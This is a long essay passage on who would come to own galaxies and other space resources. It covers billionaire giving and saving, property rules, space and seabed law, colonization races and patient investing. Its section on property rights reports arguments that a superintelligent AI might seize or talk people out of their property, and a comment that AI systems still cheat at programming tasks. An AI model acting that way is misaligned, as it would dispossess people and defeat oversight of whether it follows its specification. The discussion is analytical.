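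Tax records are better evidence. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues found that the 400 wealthiest Americans gave 0.6% of their wealth a year to charity in 2018–20, or 11% of their economic income. If wealth earned a 5% return, 0.6% of wealth would be 12% of the income from it, twice the Forethought estimate. The economist David Splinter disputes how the study measures income. He argues in a comment posted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025) that, among other problems, it counts some capital income twice and the family fortunes on the Forbes list are spread over several tax returns. He is criticizing the study's tax rates, but a smaller income figure would also raise the share of income given to charity.

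Ordinary households give away a smaller part of their income. In *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, Meer and Priday (2021) used a long-running survey of American families and found that richer households were more likely to give and gave more. Generocity (2020) reports that, in the same research, someone earning $400,000 was 27 percentage points more likely to donate in a given year than someone earning $17,000, after controlling for age, religion and other factors. But once the researchers limited the effect of outliers, families at every income level gave between about 1.4% and 2% of their income. Older studies of tax returns had made poorer people look more generous. Priday explains in EconoFact that this was partly because many "low-income" filers who itemize their donations are retired people with savings.

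Two logarithmic wants would produce a flat share of income. But The NonProfit Times' *Episode 27* also reports that the share rises with wealth, which is consistent with the increase from 2% among ordinary families to 11% among the top 400. This fivefold rise is very gradual, because the top 400 are tens of thousands of times richer than a typical family. In the model, it would put η only about 15% above θ. If the trend continued, the top 400 would have to become something like a million times richer before they gave away half. This extrapolation is crude because it combines different people and different measures of income, but it suggests a far slower shift than the one in the first table.

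The rich also differ from one another more than averages show. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) reproduces Forbes estimates of lifetime giving. Warren Buffett has given $68.3 billion, about 32% of his gifts and remaining fortune combined. The share is 1.85% for Jeff Bezos and 0.03% for Larry Page. All three are too rich for their giving to affect their own comfort, so the differences must come from what else they want or when they plan to give.

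How much the wealthy appear to give could depend a lot on timing. The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers* puts the lifetime gifts of America's 25 leading philanthropists at $275 billion by the end of 2025, up $34 billion in a year. That was 14% of their wealth, the lowest share since 2021, because their fortunes had grown faster than their giving. Yearly figures can also miss what people leave at death. Fortune (2026) reports that charitable bequests in the United States reached $62 billion in 2025, about a tenth of all giving, and that most of the money came from the wealthiest estates.

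### Wealth as a luxury good

Billionaires resemble the woman in the model in one respect, since they spend little of their money on themselves. In a note to their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that philanthropy is 20–50% of what billionaires actually pay out, because they probably reinvest most of their capital income rather than spending it on comfort or giving it to charity.

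Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared the usual economic account, that people save in order to spend later, with American household surveys from 1983 to 1995. He found that the richest 1% held far more wealth relative to their income than the account predicted, even for very patient people. They didn't run their wealth down in old age, and they made little use of annuities, which pay an income for life and so suit someone who wants to spend everything before dying. Counting home equity, the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities, but the richest 1% held only 10%.

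The richest group did not seem to be saving mainly for their children. Only 2% named an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. Practically none of the wealthy elderly people without children said that they spent more than their income. That sample was small, but estate tax records from 1982 show a similar pattern, with people who died childless leaving about as much as people with children.

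Carroll concluded that the rich benefit from holding wealth itself. His model is the one at the start of this section, with a replaced by unspent wealth and a constant added so that the first dollar of savings is worth only a finite amount. In his example, where η is 2 and θ is 1, a person with one unit of lifetime resources saves nothing. With 10 units she saves 71%, and with 100 she saves 90%. The saving rate approaches 100% as her resources grow. This makes wealth a luxury good, meaning it takes a larger share of the budget as people get richer.

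A person doesn't have to be especially greedy to shift her spending toward owning assets as she gets richer. Bill Gates was worth about $40 billion when Carroll was writing, and at a 10% return he would have had to spend over $10 million a day on things that don't last just to stop getting richer. At that level, even someone who only mildly likes owning companies or paintings would get more from another dollar spent on them than from another dollar spent on dinners.

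In *Do the Rich Save More?* (2000), Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes agree with Carroll that people with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income, but disagree about why. They found no support for preferences that shift with wealth as they do in Carroll's model, and thought that bequests and saving for emergencies fitted the data better. That may well be right for a surgeon or a lawyer, but saving for emergencies seems unlikely to explain a $40 billion fortune.

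Carroll also explains why it is hard to infer people's motives from their saving. Some rich people say they treat money as a way of keeping score, some want power or status, and some say they are building a fortune in order to give it away. As long as more wealth serves the motive better, and the benefit of an extra dollar saved falls more slowly than the pleasure of an extra dollar spent, they will all save in the same way. The differences appear only when they give the money away or leave it to heirs. Andrew Carnegie spent decades building a fortune and gave away over 90% of it before he died, while at least 11 households on the 1995 Forbes list of the richest Americans included descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817.

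A love of accumulation can lead to more giving. Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, shows in a simple model that people who enjoy holding wealth save more and so, in the long run, give more than others, whether to their descendants or to charity. A billionaire who gives away 0.03% at fifty may later give away most of his fortune, as Carnegie did, or may equally go on wanting to own more. Both kinds of billionaire would bid for claims to galaxies if these were ever sold.

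## Rules for acquiring what nobody owns

Nobody can sell a galaxy before somebody has a claim to it. The sums so far are based on an equal claim for every living person, but a civilization could allocate claims in many other ways, and no existing law provides for equal shares. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to seize resources keeps them indefinitely.

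### Seven rules compared

| Rule | Who gets the claims | What it rewards | What it wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | Whoever arrives or files first | Speed, and wanting more than others do | Effort spent on racing |
| Equal division | Everyone who counts as a person | Being counted | Bargaining to put small shares back together |
| Lottery | Random winners | Entering as often as possible | Value to satiable people, who lose from the risk |
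| Auction | Whoever will pay most | Existing wealth and strong wants | Lobbying, and the cost of running the sale |
| Existing power | Strong governments and firms | The ability to threaten others | Weapons |
| Staged release | Depends on the rule at each stage | Patience, and holding power when the next stage comes | Resources that drift out of reach |
| Common ownership | The group as a whole | Skill at winning votes | Overuse by members, or idleness when they can't agree |

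Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that the first allocation matters less than it seems to, because trade moves resources to the people who value them most. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous head starts in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. But markets measure value by what people will pay, and the first allocation helps determine how much they can pay. If one company seized every reachable galaxy, an altruist who wanted ten thousand of them might have nothing to trade for them. That company's rivals would also have no other galaxies to claim, whereas Standard Oil's rivals could look for oil elsewhere.

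Equal division requires deciding who counts. If every copy of a digital mind got a share, the rule would reward whoever made the most copies. A lottery has the same problem, and it adds risk. With 4 billion galaxies and 8 billion people, equal division would guarantee each person half a galaxy, while a lottery could give half the people a whole galaxy each and the rest nothing. A satiable person whose needs are on the scale of a tenth of a galaxy gets over 99% of what she wants from the guaranteed half-galaxy, but on average only about half as much from the lottery. Someone who values every additional unit of resources equally would be indifferent between the two.

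An auction gives claims to the highest bidders, and its effect on everyone else depends on who gets the money. If the proceeds are shared equally among all people, the result is close to equal division followed by a sale. If they go to one government, everyone else gets nothing. Auctions are also expensive, because the state must first establish its own right to the asset, then survey it, choose the size of the lots, run the sale and police the result (Lueck and Miceli 2007, *Property Law*). Buyers will bid less if they doubt that the state can protect what it sells, as they reasonably might with a distant galaxy.

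In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986), the economist David Haddock calls allocation by power "mightiest possession" and thinks it has mattered far more in history than first possession. The Normans took England even though they knew the Saxons had reached it before them. First possession needs force too, because the first person to arrive keeps nothing unless some authority will defend her claim. A milder form of allocation by power gives out shares according to past use. Governments have set fishing quotas by past catches and pollution permits by past emissions, so anyone who expects such a rule has a reason to fish or pollute more beforehand.

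Releasing resources in stages keeps the choice of rule open for longer. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's essay that restrictions on claiming space resources might start only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or that rules might lapse after 20 years unless people renewed them. Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Some galaxies drift out of reach during the wait, but the yearly loss is a tiny fraction of the total. A greater danger is that whoever gains power in the meantime will write the next rule.

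Under common ownership, a group has to keep outsiders away and stop its own members from taking too much. In Lueck and Miceli's model, each extra member makes the resource easier to guard but adds to the overuse, so there is a best group size. Goldstein and Salib object that common owners have too little incentive to put resources to good use, and that small private shares are hard to combine. They prefer medium-sized private holdings, even if people get them by being the first to seize them. Divided ownership of farmland on American Indian reservations cut output dramatically, which gives some support to their worry about small shares. But someone who owned half a galaxy would have room for almost any project without needing the neighbours' agreement.

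### What a race uses up

Claimants can lose a great deal by racing to get there first under first possession, even though nobody has to administer it. In Haddock's example, a farmer can earn 200 a year in the East. An empty plot in the West would earn her less at present, but its yield is rising by 10 a year and will reach 200 in year t, which is the best time to move. Other farmers can work this out too, so one of them will move in year t−1, giving up 10 that year to own the plot from then on, and another will move in t−2 to beat him. At an interest rate of 10%, somebody takes the plot in t−10, when it yields only 100. The losses over those ten years cancel out all the later gains, so opening up the land makes nobody better off.

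Lueck and Miceli give a general version in which a resource yields an income that grows at rate g, the interest rate is r, and establishing a claim costs C. A sole claimant would wait until the annual income reached rC, the interest on C. Racers claim the resource as soon as its future income has a present value of C, which happens when the annual income is only (r − g)C. Suppose r is 5%, g is 3% and C is 100. The sole claimant waits for an income of 5 a year and gets a claim worth 250, a profit of 150. The racers claim the resource about 30 years earlier, when the income is 2 a year and the claim is worth 100, so they make no profit.

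Claimants racing for an unowned resource make nothing when they all have the same costs. If one can claim it for 60 and everyone else needs 100, she only has to move just before the others would, so she pays 60 for a claim worth 100. If her cost is 40, the race wastes nothing. She would have chosen that moment even without rivals, because the resource then yields 2 a year, which equals 5% interest on 40. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) uses such models to explain why the law tends to recognize possession when claimants differ most.

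First possession wastes least when one claimant is far ahead, which is uncomfortable for space because that claimant then gets everything. Claimants may also have already wasted money racing to lower their costs, in this case by building better rockets or AI. A short lead could be enough to win. MacAskill notes that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that grabbed resources within the solar system could outgrow all the others without fighting them.

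*Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* finds that settlers raced faster for better land, as the theory predicts. But Leonard and Libecap conclude in *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* that first possession of river water in the American West was efficient and fair compared with the feasible alternatives, partly because it encouraged people to search for good sites. That benefit would be smaller in space, where telescopes already show where the galaxies are. Ships racing there at close to the speed of light might also use up some of the energy they were racing for.

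### Locke's condition

John Locke gave the classic defence of first possession in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people can come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Philosophers call this condition Locke's proviso. What it allows in space depends on how one reads it.

John Locke's proviso, that anyone who claims something unowned must leave "enough, and as good" for others, may forbid all claims if read strictly. The number of reachable galaxies is limited, so whoever takes the last one leaves nothing for the next person, and the proviso forbids that claim. The second-to-last claim is then forbidden too, because it leaves nothing that anyone else may rightfully take, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim. Robert Nozick describes this regress in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*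 (1974) and prefers a weaker reading, on which a claim is fair if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. Almost any claim to a distant galaxy would pass this test. The less most people want, the less they lose when somebody takes the rest, so it becomes easier to justify a few people taking nearly everything.

Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner read the proviso as giving everyone an equal share of natural resources, or of their value. Followers of the nineteenth-century economist Henry George would let anyone take land but make them pay rent on it to everyone else. On both views, people who don't want a galaxy are still compensated when someone else takes it, whereas on Nozick's view they may get nothing. The same buyers could end up with the galaxies on all three views.

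Locke also held that nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so an unused galaxy is spoiling in a fairly literal sense. Under this rule, someone could claim a galaxy if they wanted to fill it with shrines, but not if they wanted only a comfortable home. The surplus would go to people with open-ended wants, without anybody having to sell it to them.

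It is also unclear how much a claimant comes to own through her labour. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The same question applies to someone whose probe lands on one asteroid in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

### The law in force

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), which more than 110 countries have joined, makes outer space "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or by any other means. No member may therefore annex any part of space, including other galaxies. Article II mentions only national appropriation, but most lawyers think it also rules out private ownership of land, since a government can't grant title to something it may not own.

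The treaty doesn't settle who owns material that someone digs up. A US act of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell the resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies in space, while disclaiming any American sovereignty over those bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched with seven partners in 2020, state that extraction isn't in itself national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. More than 55 countries had signed the Accords by the end of 2025.

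Lueck distinguishes between rules of first possession that apply to a whole resource and those that apply only to what people take from it, as when a hunter owns the pheasant he shoots but not the flock. National laws on space resources are of the second kind, which lawyers call the rule of capture. This rule tends to cause overuse instead of a single race to claim the whole resource, because rivals can take anything left in place. If it were extended to the stars, everyone would have a reason to collect energy as fast as they could, whether or not they had a use for it yet.

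The Moon Agreement (1979), by contrast, makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, bars anyone from owning resources still in the ground, and commits its members to setting up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible. Only 17 countries belong to it, none of them a leading space power. It also covers only the solar system, so it would not apply to other galaxies even if every country joined.

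A working group of the UN's committee on outer space has been discussing the legal side of space resources since 2022. Its work plan runs until 2027, and its task is to recommend an initial set of non-binding principles. MacAskill would like new space laws to make claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement, and he thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now. Experts in space law mostly don't discuss settlement of the galaxy, presumably because they think it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

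### Orbits and radio frequencies

Satellite operators already work under something close to first possession. A satellite needs radio frequencies, and a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, also needs a position in a crowded orbit. Governments file for both on operators' behalf with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Later filers have to avoid interfering with earlier ones, so filing early is valuable even though nobody owns the orbit. For some frequencies, the ITU instead uses a form of equal division, reserving capacity for every member country whether or not it has a satellite.

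Filing for a satellite costs much less than building one, and claims far exceed use. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions. Other users objected, Tonga settled for six, and a Tongan company set out to lease them to foreign operators. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021. Andrew Falle and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2023, counted filings for over a million satellites between 2017 and 2022. In December 2025 a Chinese institute filed for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. A month later, when fewer than 20,000 satellites were working in orbit, SpaceX asked American regulators to approve up to a million.

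The ITU sets deadlines to weed out claims that exist only on paper. An operator has seven years to bring its frequencies into use. Under rules from 2019, many large constellations must then have 10% of their satellites in orbit within two more years, half within five and all of them within seven, or the ITU shrinks the claim. The original rule favored whoever filed first, and these deadlines shift the advantage to whoever can launch fastest.

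Tonga wanted income and had no use for the orbit. Some of the later filers mean to build what they propose, while others may want to keep rivals out or have something to bargain with, and no one can tell which from a filing. A permissive rule with a low entry fee therefore attracts people content with a small share as well as those with open-ended wants, because both have good reason to claim a galaxy if they think they can sell it.

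### The deep seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Lueck and Miceli note that the conference on the law of the sea rejected first possession for such minerals. The resulting 1982 UN convention made the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and put the International Seabed Authority in charge of mining there. Under the Authority's rules for nodules, a company that wants to explore must offer an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half of it for developing countries.

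Nauru and Tonga sponsored companies to explore some of these reserved areas. Both companies now belong to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. Small states had access to resources they couldn't use, and that access ended up with a firm that could use them, much as would happen with galaxies if the surplus argument is right.

The Authority has still not agreed on rules for actual mining. According to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*, the Authority's council postponed them again in July 2026. The United States never joined the convention. It claims that mining in international waters is a freedom of the high seas and that it can license its citizens to mine there under a 1980 law. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that The Metals Company turned to the US licensing process in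 early 2025. The US ocean agency has since certified the company's application to explore about 122,000 square kilometres.

The company also wants to mine a separate tract. It first applied for roughly 25,000 square kilometres in April 2025, then submitted a new application for about 65,000 in 2026 (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). It expected a decision by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation groups have sued over the agency's procedure. Their statement mentions several other pending applications (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

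The claimants here are commercial firms that expect to sell metal. The Metals Company chose the one of two authorities that seemed likely to let it start sooner, then asked that authority for more. Common ownership of the seabed binds only the countries that accept it. A similar treaty for space would fail in the same way if even one country with good rockets didn't join.

The United States is leasing the seabed in its own waters by auction. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes plans for a sale off American Samoa on 19 November 2026, which the territory's governor opposed as premature. The next day, Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported that a private company had bid $6 million to access 31.5 million acres of federal waters. That is about 19 cents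 an acre for an area nearly the size of England. Auctions raise a lot of money only when several bidders want the same thing, and the first auction of galaxies might have very few bidders.

### Enforcing a rule between galaxies

On Earth a court can deal with a thief within months, but if someone seized an occupied galaxy, the neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years. They might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than intervene. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that no system of punishment after the fact can work over such distances, so the enforcer must already be present.

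The essay takes up an idea from the space supplement to a plan called AI 2040. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry an AI far more capable than people but with a narrow job. To remain stronger than anyone else in each new colony, this AI would monitor heavy industry and the building of other AIs. It would stop any ship from leaving without a copy of itself on board, so that enforcement spread as fast as settlement. Colonists could live as they liked, except that the AI would prevent them from taking what belonged to others, breaking any rules against wasteful racing, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or attempting anything that might destroy the universe.

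The nightwatchman could also make long-distance trade possible. Suppose a man on Earth agrees to create happy minds for a woman in the Andromeda galaxy, and she agrees to run copies of him there in return. If she cheats, he won't find out for more than 2 million years, and he will have kept his side all that time. With an enforcer at each end, neither has to trust the other.

Forethought sees serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules could last forever, and the surveillance would have to be extensive. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one fault could affect every colony, but with many designs it is more likely that at least one is faulty. If each design has a 0.1% chance of a serious fault, a single design has a 0.1% chance of failing everywhere. With a thousand independent designs, the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 63%, but each design covers only a thousandth of the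 colonies. For harms that stay local, such as cruelty within one star system, the expected damage is the same either way, and using many designs prevents one fault from affecting every colony. For a harm that would spread to everyone, a single well-tested design is much safer. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the AIs would enforce only the narrow code.

If the guarantee were possible, nightwatchmen could uphold almost any rule in the table, including equal shares for people who never leave Earth. But someone would have to choose the rule before the first ship left, and be able to stop anyone who tried to leave without a nightwatchman. Otherwise a group that ignored the agreement would have the galaxies to itself for as long as it stayed ahead. Haddock argued that, for ordinary land, a rule about who was first needs a power strong enough to enforce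 it. For galaxies, that power would have to exist within the solar system while everyone is still there.

### Whether today's property rights would survive

Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, doubt that human claims would survive it. Simon Lermen (2026), in *On owning galaxies*, criticizes commentators who think that shares in AI companies will one day buy galaxies. He argues that property rights are entries in government databases, which last only while somebody powerful backs them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had the stronger army. An AI that could keep the universe would have to choose to hand it over to humans. Even an AI that respected contracts could talk people into signing everything away, and a group of AIs might recognize one another's property without recognizing ours.

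*Dos Capital*, an essay about Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of extreme inequality, makes a similar complaint. It says one of the forecast's hidden assumptions is that everyone will respect private claims forever and at any scale. It also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

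The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Lermen had tentatively listed among the believers, replied in the comments. He agreed that people would get nothing if AI turned against them, and that property wouldn't obviously survive. But he thought AI might instead follow the specification its company had written, which would probably include obeying the law and deferring to a board. The people in charge during the transition would be officials and executives, many of them rich and eager for money to keep its value. A chief executive who wanted to take over would need many colleagues to help or ignore it. Another commenter answered that a whole company might turn on the rest of the world as easily as one man might turn on his company. Others pointed out that AI systems still cheat at programming tasks, so they don't yet fully follow their specifications.

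Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that we should protect human property by letting AIs own things too. AIs would then have something to lose if the legal system collapsed, and any AI that helped rob humans would have to worry that it might be robbed next. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says he expects AIs to come to depend on the property system and find it too valuable to undermine.

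This argument holds only if the line between victims and everyone else is blurred, and history suggests that the line can be quite sharp. Haddock notes that American law treated the interior of the continent as unowned because it didn't recognize the Indians who lived there as legal owners. Settlers took the land and went on trusting one another's title deeds. *Dos Capital* warns that AIs could draw the same kind of line around humans. Assadi's argument is stronger if AI keeps improving, because each system can then expect newer ones to overtake it, which gives it reason to fear a precedent for robbing whoever has fallen behind.

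Lermen's objections are strongest against the idea that today's shareholders will own galaxies. The surplus argument requires only that some system of tradable claims exists. If a small group controlled a superintelligent AI and no member could safely get rid of the others, they might well divide space among themselves and have the AI guard the borders. They could then trade their claims, but the people with open-ended wants who ended up with the surplus would come from perhaps a few dozen people instead of 8 billion.

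## When speed and patience decide who gets more

If claims can be traded, people with open-ended wants have to offer something in exchange for other owners' galaxies. But they might also get the surplus without the contented majority agreeing to sell it. If nobody enforces claims to distant stars, the stars go to whoever arrives first. If property is perfectly safe, people who spend only a small part of their wealth will own a larger share of everything with each century.

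### Racing to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who compete for unowned stars, to learn whether they could already have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious traces. Astronomers had surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars and found that matter around each one intercepted less than 1% of its light, which seems odd if older civilizations have spread through the galaxy and use what they own.

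In the model, small ships called seeds land at oases, which are stars or other places with usable resources. Each seed grows into a colony, which builds and launches more seeds. The first seed to land at an oasis gets it, because Hanson thinks it would be especially hard to enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies have different values, and each acts on its own.

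Suppose a colony has resources R when it launches, each seed costs C, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the trip. Where every oasis is still free, the number of new colonies it founds is

G = R / (C·A).

A colony can raise G by staying longer, since R grows with time, or by sending its seeds on shorter trips, since fewer of them die, but both slow it down. If colonies at the front had a G of 2, their numbers would double every generation. Any colony that left a little earlier or flew a little farther would have a lower G but still pull ahead, and its descendants would become the front. This continues until G is 1, when going any faster would make the lineage die out. At a stable front, then, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives on average.

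Each seed's chance of success could be one in a trillion. If the risk per light year is constant, seeds twice as tough would have a one-in-a-million chance, so a colony would be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each of them. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson summarizes the selection argument by saying that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to multiply end up outnumbered.

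Colonists who fall behind don't settle down either. They still have the values that kept their ancestors at the front, so they use whatever supports fast growth and hurry after the others. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. In this model, the colonists use part of the surplus to go faster, abandon the rest, and sell none of it.

The result depends on many generations of colonies acting separately. Hanson left coordination between colonies for later work, along with slower waves of colonists who want other things. A second wave that started at the same time as the first and moved at 79% of its speed would still cover about half as much volume, and its members might want what the first wave ignored.

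### Can a civilization with other aims keep up?

Carl Shulman replied in 2012 with a story about two neighbouring civilizations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare or make things worse. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could behave like Locusts until they reached the farthest galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

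The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry an extra instruction, but any probe that can navigate between galaxies and copy itself already needs a huge store of data. The instruction might add one part in a billion to that data and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at nearly the speed of light.

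How much a speed handicap matters depends on how far the civilizations can expand. If two civilizations start a distance d apart and one is slower by a small fraction ε, geometry shows that the slower one arrives first only within a ball of radius about d/(2ε), ignoring luck and the expansion of the universe. If they start 10 light years apart and the handicap is a trillionth, the radius is 5 trillion light years, farther than anyone can reach, so the two would divide the reachable universe about equally. With a handicap of 1%, the radius is only about 500 light years, which is tiny even compared with the Milky Way. Shulman points out that our universe has a limit. In an endless one, the Locusts would eventually get almost everything, however small their advantage.

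He also expected less mutation than in living things, because computers can compare copies of a program and correct the errors. Speed is worth less towards the end of the race. Colonists in the last galaxies to be colonized have nowhere left to send ships, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn through the resources there, and they could cut back on waste well before that. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work for colonists with a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

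Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, also expects less waste than Hanson did. Hanson's colonists move between oases over many generations, but a civilization could send probes from a single solar system directly to every reachable galaxy. Selection would then act over only a few generations.

Going faster also soon takes much more mass for little extra speed. If a civilization makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Converting half the mass gives 87% of light speed, and converting 90% gives 99.5%, which leaves almost nothing to gain. One solar system could supply enough mass for 87%. Sandberg calculates that even at speeds so high that the faint radiation filling space would cause problems for the probes, a launch needs about a hundred million times as much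 mass, or roughly a thousandth of the Milky Way.

There are exceptions. If dust destroyed nearly every probe on a route, a civilization might have to send enormous numbers of them. Rivals who had all reached the same top speed might also keep launching extra probes to improve their chances of landing first.

The Eudaimonians must also hold what they have taken until they are ready to use it. Sandberg assumes that they can, because an owner who can turn matter into energy could destroy a star system rather than surrender it, leaving an invader worse off. This wouldn't deter an invader who wanted the system destroyed. If defence took a lot of resources, those meant for happy lives would go into weapons. Shulman thought that owners under threat could at least use their resources quickly, but Sandberg warns that using them too early could reduce the computation they get by a factor of 10^30,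 since the same energy can do far more once the universe is colder. A civilization that got the resources first but had to use them at once might therefore achieve almost nothing of what it wanted.

Launching too early can also lose the race. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches at once for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer rival that also launched at once would need 361 years. If the rival first takes over nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to gather resources for between 7 and 40 years, which is long enough to gain the speed it needs without leaving too late. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself. Sandberg expects that if two well-informed groups start together, the one with more resources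 will win, since it can match every launch with faster probes.

### Saving for centuries

Paul Christiano made a broader version of Shulman's point in a 2013 post comparing self-interest and altruism as reasons for hope. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. Christiano concluded that natural selection favours patience. He thought the most influential people in a thousand years would be those who today cared what happened then. Investors who care about the distant future save more, parents who care about it may have more children, and politicians who care about it use their influence on lasting institutions instead of this year's victories.

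*Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Philip Trammell, 2024) gives the standard formula for how fast an investor should spend. Let r be the return on her investments, η the elasticity of her marginal utility, and δ the rate at which she discounts future benefits just because they come later. She does best by spending a fraction r − (r − δ)/η of her wealth each year, and her wealth then grows at a rate of (r − δ)/η.

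Suppose two investors both earn 5% a year and have logarithmic utility, so η is 1 and each spends a fraction δ of her wealth a year. δ is 3% for the impatient investor and 1% for the patient one, who starts with only 1% of their combined wealth.

| Years | Impatient investor's wealth | Patient investor's wealth | Patient investor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 732 | 55 | 7% |
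| 200 | 5,405 | 2,981 | 36% |
| 300 | 39,939 | 162,755 | 80% |
| 500 | 2.2 million | 485 million | 99.6% |

The patient investor catches up after about 230 years. This date doesn't depend on the rate of return, as long as both investors earn the same rate, but it does depend on η, the curvature of their utility. If η were 2, the gap between their growth rates would be half as large and catching up would take about 460 years. The impatient investor may not mind, since after 500 years she is 22,000 times richer than when she started.

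Trammell cites results from the 1980s in which the most patient people in a society can end up with all the wealth. They can lend to everyone else and own a growing share of what others owe, so they don't need new things to invest in.

But very rich people with limited wants also spend little of what they own, and unless they give the rest away, it can grow as fast as the patient investor's wealth. Saving could therefore leave much of the surplus with people who have no plans for it.

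Patience has a sharper effect among donors who want the same thing. Trammell analysed two donors who discount the future at different rates and both pay for a public good, which benefits people whoever pays for it. The patient donor knows the impatient one will pay early on, so he saves, and because she knows he will pay later, she spends everything early. Under Trammell's formula, with the numbers in the table, she spends her 99 units over the first 168 years. By then his single unit has grown about 4,400-fold, and he is the only donor left.

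A small patient donor would lose nearly as much from a rule forcing him to spend at a high rate as from the confiscation of his whole fund. In 2021, two US senators proposed spending requirements for donor-advised funds, accounts that then held almost $150 billion people had set aside for charity. Trammell had argued in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) that patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances.

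Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, considers a donor with $10 billion who could give it to poor people now and let them invest it at 7% themselves. Bouchard also objects that waiting is worthwhile only if investments grow faster than the economy. The same condition applies to the patient investor in the table. If the world economy grew at 4% or more, her share of it would never rise, no matter how much richer she became than the impatient investor.

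Fortunes also get lost. If each year brings a 1% chance that a war, a tax or a foolish heir wipes out a fortune, that fortune has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Christiano thought heirs were a large part of the reason patient people haven't already taken over. People can pass on their influence only to children or staff who have values of their own, whereas a machine could have exactly the values its maker chose.

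Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make a similar prediction in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They argue that once AI can replace all human labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are richest at the time, or to their heirs, and among them to those who save most and invest for the longest term. They think AI might also remove the shocks that used to break up fortunes, by making the world more stable or by letting the owners live forever. *Dos Capital* objects that this assumes people would still invest sensibly when AI far outmatches their minds. If they didn't, clever sellers could take patient investors' money as easily as anyone else's.

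### Do expansionist values win?

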